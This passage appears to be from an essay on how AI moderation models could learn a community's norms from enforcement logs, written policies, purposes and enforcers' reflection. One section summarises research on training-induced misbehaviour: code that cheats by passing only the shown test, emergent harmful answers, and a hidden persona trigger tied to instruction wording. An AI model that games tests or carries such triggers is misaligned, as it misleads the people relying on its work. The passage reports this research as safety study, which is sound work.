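The spared joke is awkward for this argument because a model could predict every removal and still tell newcomers that the founders don't mind their jokes. The tickets are a worse case, since the speeding norm would vary with the driver's race. A defender can reply that removals and fines are only a small part of how people react. The moderator sent the newcomer a private warning, and an officer who writes down 9 may still lecture the driver. A model with a record of all this would learn that both acts met with disapproval.

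*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly broad notion of sanction, which covers any act or remark that conveys approval or disapproval. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved badly, the friend learns what people expect of a prime minister, even though the remark doesn't punish the prime minister. In the paper, behaviour is *normative* when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative, provided that the convention holds among people who are mostly strangers.

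The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the work on silly rules, takes a related view. In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, she says that human values "are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium". She means that values are a state that a group's interactions settle into, and that a machine taking part in the group has to keep adapting to it.

Even if norms consist in what a community sanctions, a single enforcer can be mistaken. Under Leibo and colleagues' definition, a moderator who deletes posts by a man he has quarrelled with doesn't create a norm, because he isn't following a convention that strangers share. Even the shared habits of six volunteers may be too local to count.

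Communities also judge their enforcers. Hadfield and her collaborators asked Turkana people in Kenya, whose elders settle disputes, to imagine that the elders had ordered a thief to pay three goats. According to AI2050, respondents felt less obliged to help collect the goats if the elders had not announced their meeting in every village. So a ruling can violate the group's own standards, and a record of rulings alone would not show this.

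It is harder to see how a whole community could be wrong about what its norm is. If nearly everyone in the town scolds bareheaded people, and nobody objects to the scolding, this theory leaves no further fact that could make them wrong about it. They might still be wrong morally, or scold a man whose hat they failed to see. Hart distinguished an ordinary game, where the scorer's ruling is final but players can still say he got it wrong because they share a scoring rule, from a game he called "scorer's discretion", where the score is whatever the scorer says and he cannot be wrong. An ordinary game can survive some bad rulings, but if the scorer keeps ignoring the rule and the players go along with it, they are playing a different game.

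In practice, developers should collect reactions to enforcement, such as complaints, appeals and thanks, along with records of the enforcement itself. Even then, they can't infer the intended norm if the founders and the members want different things. The sanctions theory supports learning the members' norm, because it describes the norms a group lives by, which the founders may no longer control.

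### The written rule

The argument for learning a rule's text is that following it is fair. People can read the rule before they act, those entitled to set it chose its words, and the words are the same for newcomers and regulars. A model that follows the text will at least not punish anyone who read the rule and complied. In the Sharing Game, it would treat both players' fractional offers alike, regardless of how generous they were.

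But the bicycle forum doesn't define "off-topic", so a model has to supply its own definition. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models moderate slurs, argues that a written policy can't anticipate every case and that the model must settle the remaining ambiguity when it reads a post. A developer who says the model "just follows the text" may be enforcing assumptions that nobody on the forum chose. Defenders of following the text can answer that the founders should write a better rule, and recent experiments give some idea of how much that helps.

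In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) set out to build a small model that reads whatever policy it is given. They trained it on posts with opposite labels under different policies. For example, one hate-speech policy might ban even microaggressions against many groups, while another might ban only violent threats against a few. A model that relied on a general sense of what is offensive would get many of these examples wrong, so the model had to learn to use the policy's text.

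This works only with very precise policies. The researchers had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, labelled the same posts under both versions, and examined the posts where the labels differed. They then revised the policy and repeated the process until the labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. A line such as "prohibit offensive content about protected groups" would have failed, because a model can apply it by falling back on common cultural associations.

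| Test | CoPE, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside benchmark | 84% | 84% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

CoPE had not seen the posts or policy versions in the researchers' own tests, but the test labels came from the same process as its training labels, which probably helped it. On the outside benchmark it only tied with GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. Chakrabarti and colleagues also left out policies that depend on a poster's intentions or on whether a claim is true. That excludes trolling, which Reddit moderators dispute more often than most other things.

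OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests two more policy-reading models. The larger one matched the reference labels for 46.3% of test inputs, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. The score is low partly because the models had to apply several policies at once, and a single error counted as failure. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform these models, according to OpenAI, but a log kept by tired volunteers may not provide such labels.

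### Bluesky's policy against Bluesky's cases

In the Bluesky study by Majumdar and colleagues, the best model did almost as well when given earlier moderation decisions as when given the policy text. Only 27 of the 1,000 random posts were unsafe, so a single extra false alarm could account for the gap. The scoring also favoured the policy text, because the annotators judged posts by Bluesky's label definitions, while the earlier decisions came from Bluesky's own moderation, whose labels those annotators often rejected.

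The trade-off was different for other models, such as Gemma 4. Given cases instead of the full policy, it caught 92% of the unsafe posts, up from 67%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 42% to 31%. It was also about 6.5 times slower, because it had to process the example posts and their images every time. Typical examples of each violation worked best as cases, while examples chosen to resemble the post under review led models to flag too many posts.

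The researchers also varied the text, giving the models either short definitions alone or definitions plus the principles behind the policy, its detailed rules, or both. Models that saw only the definitions flagged far more posts than the annotators did, and adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number they flagged. Because vague text made the models harsher, a model on the bicycle forum that reads only "No off-topic posts" might well delete the notice about Sunday and every joke.

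Between 95% and 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same as the level of detail changed. But most posts are easy, so the small share of decisions that changed can include most of the hard ones. Two recent papers are also less reassuring than the overall figure. *Case as Judge* (2026) cautions that even minor changes of wording can alter decisions about the same post, and *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that supplying the policy doesn't by itself make decisions stable enough.

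When two models disagreed, they usually also cited different parts of the policy. Two of the researchers judged which model's decision was better, but they agreed only weakly (Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). In disputes over whether a post was rude or safe, they preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. The researchers concluded that these judgments were substantially subjective.

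Cases can fill such gaps, but they bring back the question of whose decisions to trust. *Case as Judge* proposes a system that decides each new case by a vote among the current labels of all sufficiently similar past cases, and the operators change the policy by changing those labels. Someone who relabels the spared joke still has to decide whether it was a violation. Training on one fixed set of labels can also be hard to override with a written policy. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to Llama Guard 4, a safety model trained on its own list of harms, and it reached an F1 of only 0.24 on random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built from, given the same policy.

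### The majority or the last word

Learning from a majority makes sense if each moderator is right more often than not and their mistakes are unrelated, since most of the mistakes then get outvoted. The justification for learning from the final decision is that disputes have to end and the forum has authorised somebody to end them.

Neither argument fits the four cases very well. If most moderators spare newcomers, a model that follows the majority will learn that newcomers are allowed to break the rule. Florida's officers give discounts for similar reasons, so averaging over officers doesn't remove them. Finality doesn't make a decision correct either. Hart's scorer makes the final ruling in an ordinary game and can still be wrong. The driver's ticket for 9 mph over the limit is final if nobody contests it, even though it misstates his speed.

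One could reply that only final decisions made by the people entitled to set the rule should count. Hadfield partly supports this view in AI2050's interview.

She argues that a recognised process decides what a constitution requires, rather than discovering it, and that the answer can change as the community changes its mind. On this view, a proper ruling helps make the norm, so a developer should update the model after each one. The founders' rulings on appeal would then outrank even a thousand removals by moderators. But founders can be hasty too, and may want to reverse themselves when they compare two of their rulings.

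### The purpose of the rule

People write rules to cause or prevent something, and the wording only approximates that aim. When the wording and the enforcement conflict, knowing the aim can help identify which one is wrong. By this reasoning, the notice about Sunday is acceptable, but the joke about slipping chains is not, because it buries the one useful reply. A driver with an injured child in the car is also allowed to speed, if getting there sooner really prevents more harm.

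Most rules have several purposes. The founders wrote "No off-topic posts" to keep threads useful, but they wanted useful threads in order to help cyclists, and they wanted to help cyclists partly because they like the company. A joke in a thread about a stolen bicycle doesn't make the thread more useful, but it serves the broadest purpose, company. A model that can choose how broadly to read a rule's purpose can justify almost any decision, including ones that contradict the rule's plain wording.

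One real example is reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group sometimes use among themselves in a friendly way. A ban meant to protect the group could silence its members if a model applied it to every use of the word. But a model that made exceptions whenever it thought the ban's purpose allowed them could also excuse abuse. *Policy Over Purpose* treats it as an open question whether moderation policies distinguish friendly use from abuse, and whether models follow their own policies when those policies do.

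Purpose works better as a supplement to the text. In the Bluesky experiment, adding the policy's principles to the short definitions improved the models' F1, especially for the Qwen family, while adding detailed rules improved it for every model. Founders can also limit the damage by writing down the purpose they had in mind and letting the model use it only to choose between readings that the words allow.

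The dress code remains a problem because a developer who looks for its purpose may reach a result the townspeople would reject. The developer may find no purpose and drop the code, or may invent one, such as protection from the sun, and then excuse everybody from the code on cloudy days.

### What enforcers would endorse after comparing their decisions

The philosopher John Rawls used the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. A forum's developer could try something similar by showing Ana two nearly identical jokes, one from a newcomer that she kept and one from a regular that she removed, and asking whether she would treat them differently again and why. She could then change either decision or explain the difference.

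The argument for this target is that enforcers know more about a norm than they can state, so their decisions contain information that the text of the rule lacks. But some decisions reflect slips, favours or grudges, and enforcers would disown many of these if they saw their decisions side by side. The decisions they would still endorse should therefore be a better guide to the norm than the full set.

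On the joke, Ana can explain that both posts were off-topic and that she went easy on the newcomer, which the log couldn't show. An officer who sees that his discounts go more often to white drivers has to justify the difference or end it. An Observer who voided the selfish player's game but not the generous one's could decide to enforce the rule against fractions on both players or neither, or she could admit that she was punishing selfishness and ask for a rule against it. Any of these would end the pretext, but nobody can tell which she would choose without asking her. The neighbours would probably stand by the dress code even if they couldn't give a reason for it.

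A serious worry is that people asked to reflect will make excuses. The officer, for example, might tell the developer that the white drivers were more polite. Leibo and colleagues think that most social behaviour follows *implicit norms*, which people can apply but can't put into words, and that people often make up their reasons afterwards. They cite research in which participants with strong political loyalties misread figures that contradicted their views, and those skilled with numbers found it easier to explain such figures away.

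But an excuse of this kind can be tested. If politeness explains the discounts, the officer should give them to polite drivers of every race. The developer can check this by looking at the officer's later tickets or showing him descriptions that leave out race. People also sometimes reject their earlier judgments, as the VariErr annotators did when they reread their own explanations.

A bigger limitation is that Ana isn't a founder. The moderators could compare decisions for a week and agree on a standard that the founders dislike. To learn the intended norm, the developer has to ask the founders to judge the same pairs, or find out whether they have left the matter to the moderators. This takes time, so it suits a few hundred contested posts better than a log of 100,000. For the easy posts, the developer can apply the written rule in light of a stated purpose.

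### The same data with a different instruction

Suppose the founders confirm that the spared jokes were violations. The developer may still have thousands of old threads that mix newcomers' jokes with good repair advice, and may want a chatbot to learn the advice without the jokes. Deleting the threads would lose the advice. With *inoculation prompting*, the developer keeps the threads but trains the chatbot with an added instruction to produce the unwanted behavior, then removes the instruction when the chatbot goes into use.

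Two papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the method in October 2025. In one, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. When they added an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and hardly used capitals.

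A second experiment is closer to a forum's mixed log. Half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the model learned to use Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted habit less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. For example, if a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, the training penalty from the first section is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, and training pushes the model hard toward Spanish. If the instruction raises that probability to 95%, the penalty is only about 0.05.

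In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still learn the useful part. In one of their four settings, every training example was a program that cheated by passing only the test shown in the question. They added instructions that openly asked for the cheating, such as telling the model to write code that passes the given test and fails on anything else. Models trained with these instructions wrote more correct programs and cheated less than models trained without them. With two of the four instructions, they also wrote more correct programs than the model had before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the gain didn't come merely from changing the prompt.

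The other three settings involved restaurant ratings, agreement with users' maths answers, and toxic but persuasive replies from r/ChangeMyView. Instructions that drew out the unwanted conduct most strongly before training generally worked best, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five tests. In the fifth, the model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. Small changes in wording could still matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions asking for harmful conduct often fail to draw it out, perhaps because the model refuses.

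### When the lesson depends on the wording

Ideally, an inoculated model would learn that the conduct is acceptable only when requested. Later tests suggest that it often learns something cruder. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that models trained to write insecure code without being asked also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Models trained on the same code seemed fine if the users in the training data had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

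Dubiński and colleagues repeated the standard questions and again found almost no harmful answers from GPT-4.1 trained on the requested code. But when they put the questions inside a sentence about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were harmful. Models trained on secure code gave almost no harmful answers in either test. The effect was very weak in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues hid 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography among 3,000 harmless examples. Ordinarily trained models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question about their name used the 90 answers' unusual format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time without the instruction, but the rate was close to 100% with it. Models also gave the name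 at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". They had apparently tied the behaviour to words in the instruction more than to its meaning.

A chatbot for the bicycle forum could go wrong in the same way. If its training examples include the note "Moderators are letting newcomers joke tonight", a user who writes "Please don't joke tonight" might get a joke.

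Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues offer a partial remedy in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). They assumed that a developer can identify a clean 5% of the examples, which show the wanted conduct without the unwanted kind. They showed the model these examples under many ordinary instructions, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training, and inoculated the rest. In all six setups, the unwanted conduct then appeared less often under instructions that didn't ask for it.

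Including bad examples in the clean set made the unwanted conduct considerably more common, but inoculating good examples by mistake did little harm. A forum's developer who isn't sure whether a thread is clean should therefore inoculate it. The founders could choose the clean threads themselves, which would take far less work than judging the whole log.

None of these experiments used a record of enforcement, and Wichers and colleagues point out that a developer has to know what the unwanted conduct is before describing it. The founders therefore can't use inoculation to find out whether the spared jokes were violations, only to carry out a decision they have already made.

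### Acting while the readings stay open

Often nobody has made that decision by the time the model sees the next joke. The model can then give each of several readings a probability. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes simulated agents that do this in an orchard. The agents assume that most others follow a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. If one agent walks past ripe apples on another's land, the others raise the probability they give to a norm against taking them.

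This evidence doesn't depend on sanctions. If the forum's regulars love puns but never post them in unsolved repair threads, a newcomer has reason to think puns are unwelcome there, even if moderators have never removed one. But assuming general compliance can mislead these agents. If most members break a rule that the founders still want, the agents would conclude that the rule doesn't exist.

To choose an action, the agents subtract an expected cost from its reward:

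expected cost = sum over the norms the action would break of P(norm) × cost of breaking it

Adding this up for every possible set of norms is slow, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use two shortcuts. An agent can obey every norm whose probability exceeds a threshold, which keeps its behaviour steady and suits cases where violations have serious consequences. Alternatively, it can draw a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, follow it for a while and draw again, which helps it explore. A moderating model should probably not use the second method, because members would see it ban puns one day and allow them the next.

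Suppose the moderating model finds a joke in the thread about the stolen bicycle and estimates a 60% chance that the founders would want it removed. Wrongly removing a joke that comforted someone does 5 units of harm, wrongly leaving one up does 2, and asking the founders takes time worth 0.5 units.

| Action | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the joke | 0.4 × 5 | 2.0 |
| Leave it up | 0.6 × 2 | 1.2 |
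| Ask the founders | – | 0.5 |

The model should ask the founders about the joke. If they are on holiday, it should leave the joke up, even though it thinks the norm probably forbids it. It should remove the joke without asking only if the probability of a violation is above 5/7 (about 71%) and the founders' time is too valuable to spend on the question.

If a link looks suspicious, however, the model should take it down first and ask afterwards, because members could click it in the meantime and the model can restore it if it turns out to be legitimate. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the link is a scam, and that leaving a scam up does 50 units of harm while removing a legitimate link does 2. The expected harm is then 0.8 if the model removes the link and 30 if it leaves the link up.

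The choice is easier for a chatbot that writes answers, because the reader loses very little, perhaps 0.2, if it leaves out a joke that the founders would have allowed. With the same 60% chance that the norm forbids the joke, the expected loss is 0.08 for leaving it out and 1.2 for writing it. So the moderating model can reasonably allow a joke that the chatbot should not write, which fits the distinction between decision rules and conduct rules.

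Whoever chooses these costs is partly choosing the norm. A developer who counts a hurt member as 5 and a cluttered thread as 2 has ranked kindness above tidiness. The founders should set those numbers, or at least see them.

They should also know whom the model will consult. In AI2050's interview, Hadfield suggests that an unsure model might ask a more specialised model, or quickly "pull together a little jury". A jury of moderators will report the moderators' standard, and a jury of similar models may share the same mistaken assumption. The model should ask the founders about the intended norm, preferably about a kind of case that will recur. If 40 threads about stolen bicycles appear in a year, and each contains one such joke, one clear answer could prevent an expected loss of up to 48 points and take half a point of the founders' time.
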